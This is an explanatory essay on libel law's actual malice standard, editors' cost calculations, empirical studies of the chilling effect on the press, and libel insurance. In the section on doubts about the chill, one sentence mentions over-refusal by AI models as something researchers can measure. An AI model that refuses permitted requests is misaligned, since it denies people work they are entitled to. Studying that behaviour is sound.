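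In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Barry Lando, a CBS producer sued for libel, had to answer questions about his editorial decisions. CBS had argued that reporters and editors would stop discussing their doubts candidly if a plaintiff could later learn what they said. Justice Byron White, writing for six justices, disagreed. He wrote that the press already had its own reasons to avoid errors, and that liability for knowing or reckless ones gave it "even more reason to resort to prepublication precautions."

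The last major case on checking involved a newspaper that had done a fair amount of it before publishing. A week before a 1983 election for municipal judge in Hamilton, Ohio, the Journal News reported that the challenger, Daniel Connaughton, had offered Alice Thompson and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for their help in an investigation of the incumbent's court. The paper supported the incumbent. Its reporters had interviewed Connaughton and five other witnesses, who all denied the charge. They did not interview the sister, Patsy Stephens, although Thompson and Connaughton gave conflicting accounts and each said Stephens would support theirs. Nobody at the paper had listened to the tapes Connaughton had given it of his interview with the sisters.

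A jury awarded Connaughton $5,000 in compensation and $195,000 in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989). Justice John Paul Stevens repeated that failure to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but wrote that "the purposeful avoidance of the truth is in a different category." He thought the paper had likely avoided Stephens because a denial from her would have ended the story, while it could dismiss denials from Connaughton's supporters as partisan.

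The Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that a writer who knowingly alters a quotation shows actual malice only if the new wording materially changes the meaning.

### Does the law reward not knowing?

In *St. Amant*, White acknowledged that the test might seem to put "a premium on ignorance" and to encourage irresponsible publishers not to ask questions. The table shows the likely outcome of a suit over a false and damaging statement, depending on what the publisher did before printing it.

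| Before publication | Strict liability | Negligence | Actual malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked carefully and found no reason for doubt | Publisher loses | Publisher usually wins | Publisher wins |
| Made no check and had no serious doubts | Publisher loses | Publisher usually loses | Publisher usually wins |
| Checked, came to doubt the story seriously and ran it anyway | Publisher loses | Publisher loses | Publisher loses |
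| Deliberately avoided a source who could disprove it | Publisher loses | Publisher loses | Publisher probably loses |

Under the actual malice standard, a publisher usually wins whether he checks a story carefully or not at all. But if he checks, finds a problem and prints the story anyway, he loses. So when the plaintiff is a public figure, checking can apparently only hurt the publisher's legal position.

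This objection is too simple, because a publisher can act on what he finds. If a check shows that a story is false, he can drop it and avoid a suit. If it confirms the story, he has evidence for a trial. The check adds to his legal risk only if it leaves him with serious doubts and he still wants to publish. The objection does hold for a publisher who would print the accusation whatever he learned, because ignorance is safer for him. It also holds for some honest publishers. An editor who thinks an important accusation is probably true, but has found two good reasons to doubt it, is in more legal danger than one who never looked for any.

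Defenders of the rule reply that publishers win cases by showing how carefully they worked. St. Amant's case partly supports them. He testified that he had verified other parts of Albin's information and had affidavits from other people, and Albin had sworn to his answers in front of reporters. White cited this as evidence of good faith. In *Herbert* he added that a reporter with an innocent reason for leaving something out would surely want to give it.

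But a thorough file can also help the plaintiff. A memo in which a reporter writes "I'm not sure I believe her" may be what a good newsroom needs, but it is also close to proof of serious doubt. In *Harte-Hanks*, Stevens found it "utterly bewildering" that the paper had put substantial resources into investigating Thompson's claims and then skipped the most important witness, her sister. If the Journal News had interviewed only Thompson, it might still have lost, since she had a criminal record and was openly hostile to Connaughton, but its failure to interview her sister would have looked less deliberate.

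The objection seems right about public figures alone. The actual malice rule gives a publisher a strong legal reason not to lie but only a weak one to find out whether a story is true. But a story about a mayor usually also names other people, such as a contractor, a secretary or a neighbor, who might sue as private people and need to prove only negligence. An editor cannot be sure beforehand how a court will classify them. It is easier to check the whole story, so the negligence rule probably leads editors to check claims about some public figures more carefully than they would under the actual malice rule alone.

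### How a true story gets dropped

In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer turned Brennan's worry about self-censorship into a general theory. Schauer argued that every law deters people, and that there is nothing wrong with deterring what the law may properly forbid. But courts make mistakes and nobody can predict them perfectly, so some people will avoid lawful speech for fear of losing a case they ought to win. Judges cannot eliminate these mistakes, but they can design rules that wrongly punish less protected speech and let more unprotected speech go unpunished. Schauer thought they should do so because the First Amendment makes wrongly suppressing protected speech the worse mistake.

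The editor's side of this argument fits into an inequality. An editor who cares only about the paper's finances will publish if

*b* > *s*(*d* + *wD*),

where *b* is what the story is worth to the paper, *s* is the chance of a suit, *d* is the cost of defending it, *w* is the chance of losing, and *D* is the damages if the paper loses. The paper pays *d* whenever somebody sues, but pays *D* only if it loses.

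Suppose three employees tell a reporter that a county purchasing chief is taking kickbacks. They are telling the truth, but two of them are too frightened to testify. The story is worth $20,000 to the paper. There is a 2 percent chance of a suit, which would cost $500,000 to defend, plus $2 million in damages if the paper lost.

If the paper has to prove the story true in court with one willing witness, its chance of losing might be 0.5. The expected cost is then 0.02 × ($500,000 + $1,000,000) = $30,000, and the editor drops the story. If the official must prove actual malice, the paper's chance of losing might be 0.1, because the reporter had good reason to believe the sources. The expected cost falls to 0.02 × ($500,000 + $200,000) = $14,000, and the editor runs the story. With these figures, the editor will publish whenever the chance of losing is below 0.25.

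In the inequality, the editor's decision depends on the chance of losing in court rather than on whether the story is true. That chance can be high for a true story if its witnesses are frightened, and low for a false story if its source is a convincing liar.

A check can also make a story worth publishing. Suppose the paper has to prove truth, and for $3,000 a researcher can find bank records that cut the paper's chance of losing from 0.5 to 0.1. The total cost is then $17,000, and the editor publishes a better-documented story than the reporter brought in. If the records had cost $7,000 to find, the total would have been $21,000 and the editor would have dropped the story.

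The same figures illustrate what worried the critics of *St. Amant*. Once the actual malice rule has cut the chance of losing to 0.1, a check that halves it to 0.05 saves the paper only $2,000, so an editor concerned only with libel would not spend $3,000 on it. The researcher's work saved $16,000 when the chance of losing was 0.5. By protecting the press more strongly, the Court made it safer to publish stories that papers could not prove, but it also reduced what a publisher would pay to confirm them.

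No rule about fault removes the cost of the defense. Even if the paper were certain to win, the expected cost of publishing would be 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000, so an editor would drop a true story worth $8,000. In his dissent in *Herbert*, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that editors might decide what to publish according to "the expense of vindication" more than the risk of liability. White accepted that requiring plaintiffs to prove something about the editorial process would probably make lawsuits more expensive, but he left it to trial judges to control the questioning. If pretrial questioning raised the cost of a defense in the kickback example to $900,000, the expected cost would be $22,000 even with a 0.1 chance of losing, and the editor would drop the story again. CBS won Herbert's suit in 1986, thirteen years after the broadcast.

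The public can lose much more than the newspaper does when a story is dropped. Suppose the kickback story would save the county's taxpayers $200,000. The editor would still compare only its $20,000 value to the paper with the $30,000 legal risk. Libel law makes a publisher pay for the harm it does to the people it names, but nobody pays the publisher for the benefits to everyone else. Most of the $30,000 is not even a cost to society as a whole, because damages would move money from the paper to the official.

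A weakness of this argument is that a rule protecting true stories also protects false ones. If the three employees were lying, a 0.1 chance of losing would let the paper publish their lies, and an innocent official would probably get nothing. Whether the public gains overall depends on how many of the stories published because of the rule are true and how much they matter. Neither Schauer nor the Court had a figure for that, and Schauer's conclusion rests on a judgment about whether it is worse to deter a true story or to protect a false one.

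The inequality also treats a 2 percent chance of a $2.5 million bill as equivalent to a certain bill of $50,000. A large chain might see it that way, but a small weekly that would have to close after one bad verdict will be more cautious unless an insurer takes on most of the risk. Researchers later tried to measure, through surveys, how often editors drop stories for such reasons.

### The attempt to overturn Sullivan

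In 2019 Justice Clarence Thomas called on the Court to reconsider *Sullivan*, arguing that the actual malice rule had no basis in the Constitution's original meaning. In July 2021 he and Justice Neil Gorsuch both dissented when the Court declined to hear another libel case, *Berisha v. Lawson*. Gorsuch largely applied the old argument about ignorance to the internet. He suggested that publishing without investigation, fact-checking or editing had become the best legal strategy, which put outlets with expensive standards at a disadvantage.

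Barbas warns that abandoning the rule could have devastating effects on free speech, and points to how Alabama officials used libel law before 1964. That history is a strong argument against strict liability with unlimited damages, but a weaker one against requiring public figures to prove only negligence, since a publisher could then protect itself by taking reasonable care.

The Supreme Court needs four votes to hear a case and five to overrule a precedent. In March 2025 it turned down a petition from the casino developer Steve Wynn asking it to overrule *Sullivan*. The rule was still in force in 2026, when Judge Adams stated it as the standard for public figures in ruling on Robert Starbuck's suit against Google.

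The effect of overruling Sullivan would depend heavily on what replaced it. Suppose public officials had to prove only negligence, and this raised the paper's chance of losing in the kickback example to 0.3. Publishing without a check would have an expected cost of $22,000, so the editor would drop the story. If the $3,000 search for bank records lowered the chance to 0.1, the expected cost including the search would be $17,000, and the editor would pay for the search and publish. Under strict liability, the search would help only if it found enough to prove the story in court. If a careful search found nothing, the paper would have only its two frightened witnesses to prove a true story, and the expected cost would be $33,000.

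## 1985 to 2026: what studies of the chilling effect measured

When the Supreme Court ruled out strict liability for libel in *Gertz* (1974), it relied on a prediction that publishers would otherwise censor themselves. Justice Byron White, dissenting, found it incredible that the threat of suits from private citizens was stopping the press from printing the truth. He knew of "no hard facts to support that proposition, and the Court furnishes none."

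Researchers began looking for evidence of the chilling effect in the mid-1980s, when General William Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS and the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's against Time were, by some estimates, costing millions of dollars to defend.

### A questionnaire for every daily newspaper

*An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect* reports a survey that Renas, Hartmann and Walker sent in early 1986 to the managing editors of all 1,688 US daily newspapers listed in a trade yearbook. They defined three legal standards (actual malice, negligence and strict liability) and described four items that a newspaper might print. Editors rated their willingness to publish each item under each standard, from 0 (absolutely unwilling) to 10 (absolutely willing).

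The items all concerned public officials. A citizens' group wanted to buy a half-page advertisement calling a member of the city planning board the "kingpin" of the local pornography business, and a staff member had confirmed that the board member owned several adult bookstores. A news story quoted a citizen who called the mayor "the biggest slumlord in the city" at a council meeting. An editorial, based on six months of news stories, accused the police chief of sometimes lying to the city council. A humor columnist joked that the county administrator was so cheap he was building his own casket and digging his own grave.

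A panel of defamation lawyers reviewed the items. Several advised against printing the advertisement as written, but almost all of the panel thought the joke was safe.

The researchers got 206 usable replies, a response rate of 12.2 percent. The table shows the percentage of these editors who became less willing to print each item when a standard more favorable to plaintiffs replaced actual malice.

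| Item | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement about the planning board member | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| News story about the mayor | 33.5 | 49.5 |
| Editorial about the police chief | 29.6 | 42.2 |
| Joke about the county administrator | 23.3 | 35.9 |

About 59 percent of the editors became less willing to print at least one item under a negligence standard, and about 71 percent did under strict liability.

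These percentages count any drop, so an editor whose score fell from 10 to 9 counts the same as one whose score fell from 10 to 0. The average drops under negligence were fairly small. Editors who had given the mayor story a 10 under actual malice lowered their score by an average of 0.7 points under negligence and 2.2 points under strict liability. Depending on the item, the share of editors who were absolutely willing to publish fell by 10 to 17 percentage points under negligence and by 14 to 29 points under strict liability.

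The answers about the joke raise a doubt about the method. No reader would take the joke as a statement of fact, so it should be safe under all three standards, and an editor sure of that would circle the same number for each. Yet 23.3 percent of the editors gave it a lower number under negligence. Perhaps they did not trust courts to recognize a joke. But the questionnaire also printed the three scales together, so editors could easily guess what the researchers expected, and some may have answered accordingly. If the 23.3 percent is all noise, subtracting it from the results for the other items leaves a real effect of negligence on only 6 to 11 percent of editors. That probably understates the effect, since fear that a court will get an easy case wrong is part of what Schauer meant by a chilling effect.

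The low response rate is another problem. The newspapers in the sample resembled American dailies in circulation and region, but their editors may have been unusual. Editors had a reason to reply if they were frightened and wanted to exaggerate their fear, or if they were proud and wanted to deny having any. During a pretest, several editors said that anyone who did the job properly had no need to think about the libel standard. Renas and colleagues argue that these biases at least partly cancel out, which is possible, but they could not measure either one.

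The survey also doesn't quite address White's point, which was about suits by private citizens. It doesn't show whether a stricter rule would have improved accuracy, either. Editors were instructed to assume that the newspaper had followed its normal procedures, so they couldn't say that they would send the reporter back for more evidence. An editor who would have held the police chief editorial for a week to confirm it and then printed it might have circled the same low number as one who would never have printed it.

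### Which newspapers drew back most

For every item except the advertisement, a change in the rule affected editors who were unsure about publishing more than those who badly wanted to print the item or had already decided against it. For the mayor story, the effect was largest among editors who had rated it about 6 under the actual malice standard.

Newspapers drew back less if they had a local competitor or sold many of their copies on the street rather than by subscription. Both kinds had more to lose from a dull front page. The statistical support is modest. Competition had a significant effect in five of the twelve main regressions and street sales in three, at a lenient threshold that chance alone would pass about one time in ten.

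Renas and colleagues found no evidence that small newspapers were the most frightened, even though a third of their sample had a circulation of 10,000 or less. If anything, large newspapers held back more. A large newspaper can better afford a lawyer, but it is also a more attractive target for a libel suit.

A newspaper's reaction to a stricter rule also depended on its history in court. Newspapers that had been sued in the previous fifteen years without paying damages reacted more strongly than those that had not been sued. Newspapers that had paid damages reacted less, because they were already less willing to publish under the actual malice standard and so had less room to become more cautious.

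The journalist Michael Massing reached a similar conclusion by interviewing more than 150 editors and media lawyers for a 1985 article in the Columbia Journalism Review. He collected many examples of stories that newspapers had dropped for fear of a suit. Renas and colleagues report that he found editors whose newspapers had paid damages especially sensitive to the threat. Unlike a questionnaire about imaginary stories, Massing's examples show that newspapers did drop stories, but they don't show how often.

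### What plaintiffs wanted

At the University of Iowa, Randall Bezanson, Gilbert Cranberg and John Soloski surveyed people who had sued for libel between 1974 and 1984, about seven in ten of whom had sued news media. Only a fifth said they had sued for money. Most said they wanted to restore their reputation or punish the publisher.

Few public officials and public figures won, yet the vast majority of plaintiffs said they would sue again even knowing the outcome. Filing a suit let them publicly declare the story false, and those who lost could blame a technicality. Plaintiffs may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they wanted money, but if money was their main aim, it is harder to explain why they would repeat a losing case.

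This weakens one of the hopes behind *Sullivan*, that the actual malice rule would discourage libel suits. The rule makes plaintiffs less likely to win, but if most of them want to contest the story in public, it may not deter many of them. A newspaper then saves on damages but still pays its lawyers. A quick correction would be much cheaper and would give many plaintiffs what they said they wanted, as the New York World's Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play had hoped in 1913.

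### Counting accusations in print

Researchers can also study what newspapers printed instead of relying on editors' accounts of themselves. *Defamation law's chilling effect* (Dent and Kenyon, 2004) compared more than 1,400 articles from Australian and American newspapers. Australian publishers generally had to prove their accusations true, much as American ones had before 1964. The American articles contained apparently defamatory allegations at nearly three times the rate of the Australian ones. Australian newspapers seemed especially reluctant to accuse companies, and some American articles contained far more extreme commentary than anything in the Australian sample.

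Libel law is an obvious explanation, but the two countries differ in other ways. In *Investigating Chilling Effects*, Kenyon (2010) later used a similar count to compare news in Australia, Malaysia and Singapore, whose libel laws all have English origins. He found the press much more constrained in Malaysia and Singapore, where other laws also restrict speech and the owners of major newspapers have close ties to the government. Malaysian news websites were notably bolder than Malaysian newspapers, though both could face libel suits. Kenyon concluded that the strength of civil society and political opposition mattered a lot, since both were stronger in Malaysia than in Singapore.

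Libel laws with the same wording can also carry very different risks. In Singapore, libel suits bankrupted eleven opposition politicians in the twenty years to 1993, and bankruptcy made them ineligible to sit in parliament.

In Australia, two companies controlled most of the newspapers. Renas and colleagues found that newspapers without competitors were more cautious, so concentrated ownership might explain some of the difference from the United States. Libel law probably explains some of it too, especially the caution about companies, which can afford to sue. One comparison between two countries cannot separate these causes.

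Even if libel law explained the whole gap, the count would not show whether the public had lost anything. Dent and Kenyon classed an allegation as defamatory if it would damage somebody's reputation, whether or not it was true. American newspapers may have been exposing three times as much wrongdoing, or making many more false accusations. Somebody would have had to investigate the allegations to find out.

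### Stories that lawyers cut and stories that nobody proposes

The leading British study is *Libel and the Media* (1997), by Eric Barendt and three colleagues. According to its publisher, Oxford University Press, they interviewed editors, journalists and lawyers, and covered newspapers, broadcasters, and book and periodical publishers. *Lange and Reynolds Qualified Privilege* (Kenyon 2004) summarizes their distinction between direct and structural chilling effects. In a direct chill, a lawyer recommends changing or cutting something. In a structural chill, journalists have absorbed the law's restrictions so thoroughly that they avoid certain stories on their own.

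In the case of the three employees who say that a county purchasing chief is taking kickbacks, the chill is direct if the newspaper's lawyer removes the chief's name from the story. The newsroom still has the earlier draft. The chill is structural if the reporter never calls the employees back because the newspaper doesn't run that kind of story, so nobody writes a draft.

Structural chill can make a newsroom look free, because its lawyer finds little to cut when nobody writes anything risky. So the lawyer who said in the 1940s that he rarely had to suppress a whole story may have worked for a newspaper whose journalists either weren't worried about libel or had learned to avoid risky stories.

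### Small publishers online

By 2013 many people were publishing local news without an employer, an editor or a lawyer. Townend (2014), in *Online chilling effects in England and Wales*, surveyed two groups of them about the previous five years. One was a general group of 107 journalists and online writers, whom she reached through industry websites and social media. The other was 86 people who ran "hyperlocal" sites, which cover a single town or neighborhood.

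In the general group, 57 percent said they sometimes abandoned stories in the public interest because of libel law, and 62 percent said they sometimes changed such stories substantially. The hyperlocal publishers were much less affected. Among them, 61 percent said they never abandoned stories for this reason, and 53 percent said they never changed them substantially.

Townend found that people with more legal training and resources seemed to be more affected by libel law, even though the hyperlocal publishers had far less protection. Only 3 percent of those publishers had legal insurance for their own site. The people with more training and resources may have been covering riskier subjects, since many local sites rarely investigate anybody. They may also have recognized dangers that the others missed. One respondent gave a clear example of structural chill, saying that specialist knowledge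 of libel and privacy law stopped them from "even thinking" of stories that might run into trouble.

Legal threats were common but almost never led to court. Forty-six percent of the general group and 35 percent of the hyperlocal group had received a libel threat. Townend asked the hyperlocal publishers what happened next, and 24 of them described 148 outcomes. In 113 cases the complainant took the matter no further. In 32 the publisher apologized, corrected the item or removed it, without paying anything. None of the threats led to a court claim, so a study that counted only lawsuits would have missed them.

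The survey does not show how many of the 32 complaints were justified. Some of the publishers had presumably libeled somebody and put it right, which is how the law ought to work. Others may have taken down something true because they could not afford to defend it.

University of Sheffield researchers heard more about such letters when they interviewed 31 journalists and editors, four media lawyers and 14 other experts in 2023. Nineteen of the journalists brought up defamation without prompting. An experienced editor described a well-known trick in which a lawyer sends a stern letter to a local newspaper that cannot afford to fight, and the newspaper apologizes whether or not the claim has merit. One of the lawyers estimated that even a fairly simple libel case in England could cost a publisher £1 million in its own legal fees.

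The clearest example of a lost story in those interviews came from the trade newspaper Schools Week, which had planned to report consultants' daily fees after a government website briefly published them by mistake. The consulting firm threatened to seek an injunction. Fighting it would probably have cost more than £100,000 whatever the outcome, so the newspaper dropped the story. The dispute had little to do with false statements, and editors also told the researchers that threats had been shifting from libel toward privacy and confidentiality, where the truth of a story is often no defense.

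### Reasons to doubt the chill

Sceptics point out that editors have many reasons to drop a story and that libel is one of the more respectable ones. One of Chafee's sources made the same point in the 1940s. Cheer (2008), in *Reality and Myth*, lists pressure from owners, politicians and advertisers among the other reasons. She cites a New Zealand council that reportedly threatened to withdraw its advertising from a newspaper over coverage of a bad investment. An editor who gave in to such a threat might well prefer to tell a researcher that libel risk was the reason.

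Cheer surveyed the New Zealand media in 2001 and compared their answers with court files and what defamation lawyers told her. She found that libel law had some chilling effect but not an excessive one. All three sources supported this finding, which makes the study one of the more careful ones. But 68 of her 225 respondents were advertising agencies and public relations firms, which seldom investigate anyone, so the survey may understate the effect on newsrooms.

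The American journalist Nat Hentoff, a defender of free speech, had said something similar on ABC News in the 1980s. He called self-censorship pervasive in journalism but said there was no big chill from libel, "just a little frost," according to a transcript in the CIA's files.

More recently, campaigners have compiled lists of SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), suits meant to silence critics. *SLAPPs in England and Wales* (Wragg, 2024) examined the cases that an influential European coalition relied on and concluded that its figures were seriously inaccurate, because some of the claims were not SLAPPs under any definition. Wragg also objects that a definition favored by British campaigners could cover a claimant who only wanted to clear her name. The Society of Media Lawyers, whose members act for both claimants and publishers, funded his work, which is a reason to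 read it carefully. But his point about definitions is sound, because a list that mixes legitimate claims with abusive ones cannot show how much lawful speech people are suppressing.

Surveys of journalists have a related weakness. The media services company Medianet found in 2022 that 49 percent of Australian journalists had withheld information they knew to be true because they feared a defamation suit. This is about as close as anyone has come to the fact White wanted. But the journalists judged for themselves what was true, and the figure counts one who left out a single name the same as one who dropped ten investigations. Townend acknowledges in her thesis, *Defamation, privacy & the 'chill'*, that such answers are difficult to verify and that people with an interest in legal problems may be more likely to respond.

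A better study would investigate whether the stories that newspapers dropped for legal reasons were true. Newspapers would have to hand over their most sensitive files, and researchers would still miss every story that nobody had proposed. Over-refusal by an AI model is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask the model the same question repeatedly.

The sceptics are right that nobody knows how many true stories the public has lost, but they are less convincing if they mean that the number is small. Researchers have used interviews, surveys and counts of printed allegations, which have different weaknesses, and in every country studied they found at least some caution that they or journalists attributed to libel law.

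### Who benefits from the caution

The chilling effect most benefits people who can afford to sue and are known for doing so. *The Economics of Weaponized Defamation Lawsuits* (Acheson and Wohlschlegel, 2018) analyzes how a public figure can use a suit to discourage later criticism. A reputation for suing raises the expected cost of every future story about that person, including true ones, so a suit can be worth bringing even if the damages don't cover the legal fees.

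A plaintiff can also choose a weak target. Reason (1992) reported that the shoe company L.A. Gear sued a small newsletter, Sporting Goods Intelligence, over an article predicting a decline in the company's earnings. The libel defense lawyer Bruce Sanford said that large news organizations often pick up stories from small publications, so frightening the small ones can keep bad news from spreading.

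The chilling effect puts publishers with less money at a disadvantage, though the evidence about size is mixed. The Law Gazette reports that the Guardian spent well over £6 million when the actor Noel Clarke sued it for libel. The judge found that Clarke was not a credible witness and that he and his lawyers had driven up the costs. Few local newspapers could have afforded to fight that case long enough to win it. Yet Renas and colleagues found that small newspapers were no more easily deterred than large ones, and the smallest publishers in Townend's study were the least deterred. These findings are compatible with a disadvantage for poorer publishers if most small publishers seldom write anything that would provoke an expensive suit. The small publishers at a disadvantage are those that investigate powerful people.

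The subjects most affected seem to be those where the accusation is serious and the proof depends on witnesses. Dent and Kenyon found particular caution about companies. Edge of the Crowd reports that Australian journalists in the 2022 survey named political corruption and sexual misconduct as affected subjects. In *Cold comfort*, Townend and Doughty examine how libel and privacy law have limited women's public allegations of abuse by men, where there are often only two witnesses, one of them the plaintiff. They note that the campaign for libel reform in England between 2010 and 2013 ignored these limits.

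### Better checking under a more lenient rule

None of these researchers compared what newspapers printed with the facts, so none showed that stricter liability made published work more accurate. The most relevant evidence comes from a change in English law that made liability less strict.

English publishers traditionally had to prove that an accusation was true, however carefully they had investigated it. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), the House of Lords gave them a defense for responsible reporting on matters of public interest, even if the accusation turned out to be false. Courts considered, among other things, what the publisher had done to verify the story, how urgent it was and whether it included the other side. This resembled the reward for checking that Justice Fortas had wanted in *St. Amant*.

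A few years later, Kenyon interviewed 50 leading defamation lawyers in London, Melbourne and Sydney. The interviews suggested that the new defense was changing how the English media behaved before publication and encouraging more balanced reporting. Australia had also created a defense for publishers who behaved reasonably, but only for political subjects. Lawyers there regarded it as barely usable, mainly because publishers struggled to convince courts that they had been reasonable. An Australian editor who paid for extra checking could not count on any legal benefit.

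These are lawyers' impressions, and a balanced story can still be wrong. The English defense also sometimes protected publishers who had checked nothing. In one case, a newspaper printed accusations that two sides in a Saudi political dispute had made against each other. The newspaper had not tried to verify them, but the Court of Appeal protected it because it had reported them neutrally and had not adopted them as its own.

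Some journalists say that the fear of a suit makes them more careful. One investigative reporter told the Sheffield researchers about a system in which every fact in a story has a footnote, and a colleague who did not work on the story checks each one. If the story mentions rain, the reporter has to supply a weather report. One of Townend's respondents, at a small organization, said they responded to the threat of libel mainly by making sure they had documents for everything before publishing. But this took time and money that they often lacked, so they could not pursue some stories as far as they wanted.

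## 1930s to 2026: how insurers shape what is published, and how they treat AI

Libel insurance in the United States goes back to 1930, when William Allen White, the editor of the Emporia Gazette in Kansas, wrote to the Employers Reinsurance Corporation urging it to sell cover against libel suits. Abraham reports that it apparently did. Most publishers thought the risk was too small to justify the premium.

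Demand for libel insurance grew after the Second World War. Business Week reported rising premiums in 1946, and the Chicago Tribune reported in 1951 that some publications had lost their policies because of "excessive judgments." Barbas treats both developments as part of the libel crisis of the 1950s, but they show that insurers were nervous before the Reynolds verdict of 1954. Publishers expected rates to climb again after the Butts verdict of 1963.

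Some media companies set up their own insurer. It was incorporated in Bermuda in 1961 and began writing libel cover in 1963, according to Mutual Insurance Company's *Libel Insurance & Coverages*. By the mid-1980s it covered many of the leading US newspapers.

### The insurance crisis of the 1980s

Henry Kaufman's 1986 paper, *Trends in Damage Awards, Insurance Premiums and the Cost of Media Libel*, gives the fullest figures on what libel cost the media and their insurers. It compares jury awards against media companies in three periods.

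| Period | Share of trials the media lost | Average award | In 1986 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1964 | 73% | $128,933 | $475,764 |
| 1964–1977 | 70% | $180,597 | $480,388 |
| 1980–1984 | about 75% | $2,043,702 | not adjusted |

Adjusted for inflation, the average libel award in the early 1980s was more than four times what it had been before *Sullivan*. It was also about three times the average award in medical malpractice cases, where plaintiffs often had huge hospital bills.

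Three awards of more than $25 million each account for much of this. Together they made up at least $75 million of the roughly $165 million awarded in 81 verdicts from 1980 to 1984. Kaufman declined to give a median, which would have been far lower than the average. Appeals courts also reversed 60 to 70 percent of the judgments against the media, and the average award that survived every appeal was under $100,000. No media defendant had to pay a libel award of a million dollars or more until 1988.

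Kaufman cites an estimate that 80 percent or more of what insurers spent on media libel cases went on defense rather than on paying plaintiffs. One leading insurer's representative thought the cost of defending an average litigated case in a large city had doubled in four years, from $75,000 to $150,000, and most of those cases ended before trial. So winning a typical case cost more than paying the average award that survived appeal. Kaufman partly blames *Herbert v. Lando*, which let plaintiffs question journalists at length about their state of mind.

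Insurers raised their prices and offered less cover. Small newspapers and broadcasters that bought cover through trade associations saw premiums more than double after 1984. Companies that bought their own policies typically paid 200 to 300 percent more. Larger companies that had paid the first $10,000 or $20,000 of each claim now had to pay the first $75,000 or $100,000. CNA left the market, and Lloyd's of London was reportedly turning away new customers. The insurers were themselves struggling to buy reinsurance, the cover an insurer takes out against its own largest losses.

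Kaufman wanted the law to give publishers more relief, and he used data from the Libel Defense Resource Center, a clearinghouse for the media. His premium figures come from an informal review and trade reports. The shortage was also temporary. In a note added before publication, he wrote that rates had leveled off and the feared collapse had not happened. He attributed this to another turn in the general cycle of liability insurance, so the jump in premiums is poor evidence that libel had suddenly become much more dangerous.

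His point about defense costs has held up better. In 2001 an executive at the insurer Chubb told Insurance Journal that defense was often the larger expense, and Abraham's more recent inquiries suggest it makes up about 75 percent of the total. The executive also said that by then all the major media organizations bought libel cover in some form. Chubb's average premium was between $15,000 and $40,000 a year. Employers Reinsurance, which White had written to, had recently left the business.

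Small publishers were less likely to have libel insurance. Nieman Lab's *The rise of single-serving libel insurance* (2009) reports that 10 of 13 news start-ups had none, though it acknowledges that the sample was small and arbitrary. An insurer had to charge about $2,500 a year for a custom policy to recover the cost of assessing one newsroom. Most start-ups would not pay that, and too few bought policies for the price to fall.

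### What a policy pays for

This cover is now usually called media liability insurance. Insurers generally don't write it on standard forms, as the Association of Corporate Counsel notes, so terms vary widely. OneBeacon's *Media Advantage Policy* (2005) is a useful example because it is short and fairly generous.

The insurer agrees to pay for claims of defamation, invasion of privacy, copyright infringement and many other claims over what the publisher gathers or prints. A separate clause covers negligent errors in content, such as a wrong instruction that costs a reader money. The insurer also covers punitive damages where the law allows.

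Any written demand for money or other relief counts as a "claim", even if it is groundless or never becomes a lawsuit. This matters because so few libel threats reach a court. The insurer will also pay a lawyer's reasonable fees for answering a request for a correction, but not the cost of reprinting or recalling anything, or of the time the publisher's own staff spend on the case.

The publisher pays the first part of each claim, called the retention, and legal fees count toward it. The insurer then pays up to a fixed limit. Under this policy, as under most, legal fees also use up the limit, so a long defense leaves less money for a verdict.

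Suppose a publisher has a $250,000 retention and a $1 million limit. It spends $600,000 on lawyers, loses, and owes $800,000 in damages, for a total of $1.4 million. The publisher pays the first $250,000 and the insurer pays the next $1 million. The publisher also pays the remaining $150,000, for $400,000 in all.

Repeated statements usually count as one event. If a newspaper runs ten articles that repeat the same accusation against the same person, OneBeacon treats them as a single occurrence with one retention and one limit.

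Many libel insurers exclude "dishonest" or "malicious" acts, which would seem to include printing what the publisher knows to be false. But public figures can win only by proving actual malice, so an exclusion that applied to every such case would remove much of the coverage publishers thought they were buying. Abraham says that both sides understand actual malice to be covered, and he expects that an insurer who argued otherwise would lose, though he found no reported case on the question. OneBeacon's policy avoids the question because it has no general exclusion for knowing falsehood. It excludes only narrower things, such as intentionally false advertising of the publisher's own products.

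A publisher and its insurer can also disagree about whether to settle. The insurer may prefer to pay a plaintiff $50,000 rather than spend $150,000 proving that the story was right. The publisher may refuse in order to discourage other suits, as the New York Times did under Adolph Ochs. Some policies have a "hammer clause" for such disputes. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Media Liability Insurance*, a publisher that refuses a settlement its insurer wants can lose its cover or have it drastically reduced.

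Neither OneBeacon's policy nor the Bermuda mutual's has a hammer clause. A publisher insured with OneBeacon can settle small claims itself but needs the insurer's consent for larger ones. If the publisher wants to keep fighting a claim and the insurer doesn't, they go to negotiation or mediation. The publisher also keeps sole control over corrections, whereas some other insurers want a say in them. Their involvement could delay a correction that would have satisfied the person the story was about, but an insurer may well press for a prompt correction because it can limit damages.

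### Why an insured paper may run a story it would have dropped

Insurance changes the editor's calculation about the story on the county purchasing chief who was taking kickbacks. The editor dropped that $20,000 story because it carried a 2 percent chance of a suit. Defending a suit would cost $500,000, and there was an even chance of losing and possibly owing another $2 million in damages.

If the paper instead has a policy with a $250,000 retention and a limit high enough to cover the rest, the most it can pay for one suit is $250,000. The expected cost of publishing is then at most 0.02 × $250,000 = $5,000, plus whatever the story adds to its premiums. The paper owes this year's premium whether or not it runs the story. A suit could raise later premiums, but the increase would have to total $750,000 before the editor should drop the story, so the paper probably runs it.

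The limit matters as much as the retention. If the insurer will pay no more than $1 million, the paper pays $250,000 when it wins and $1.5 million when it loses. The expected cost is then $17,500, which is just low enough for the editor to publish.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check. Without insurance, the $3,000 search for bank records saved the paper $16,000 by cutting its chance of losing from 0.5 to 0.1. With the high limit, the search saves the paper nothing directly, because defense costs alone use up the $250,000 retention, which the paper pays whether it wins or loses. The insurer gets the $16,000 saving instead, but it doesn't know that the bank records exist. With the $1 million limit, the search would still save the paper $10,000, so a lower limit preserves some of the incentive to check.

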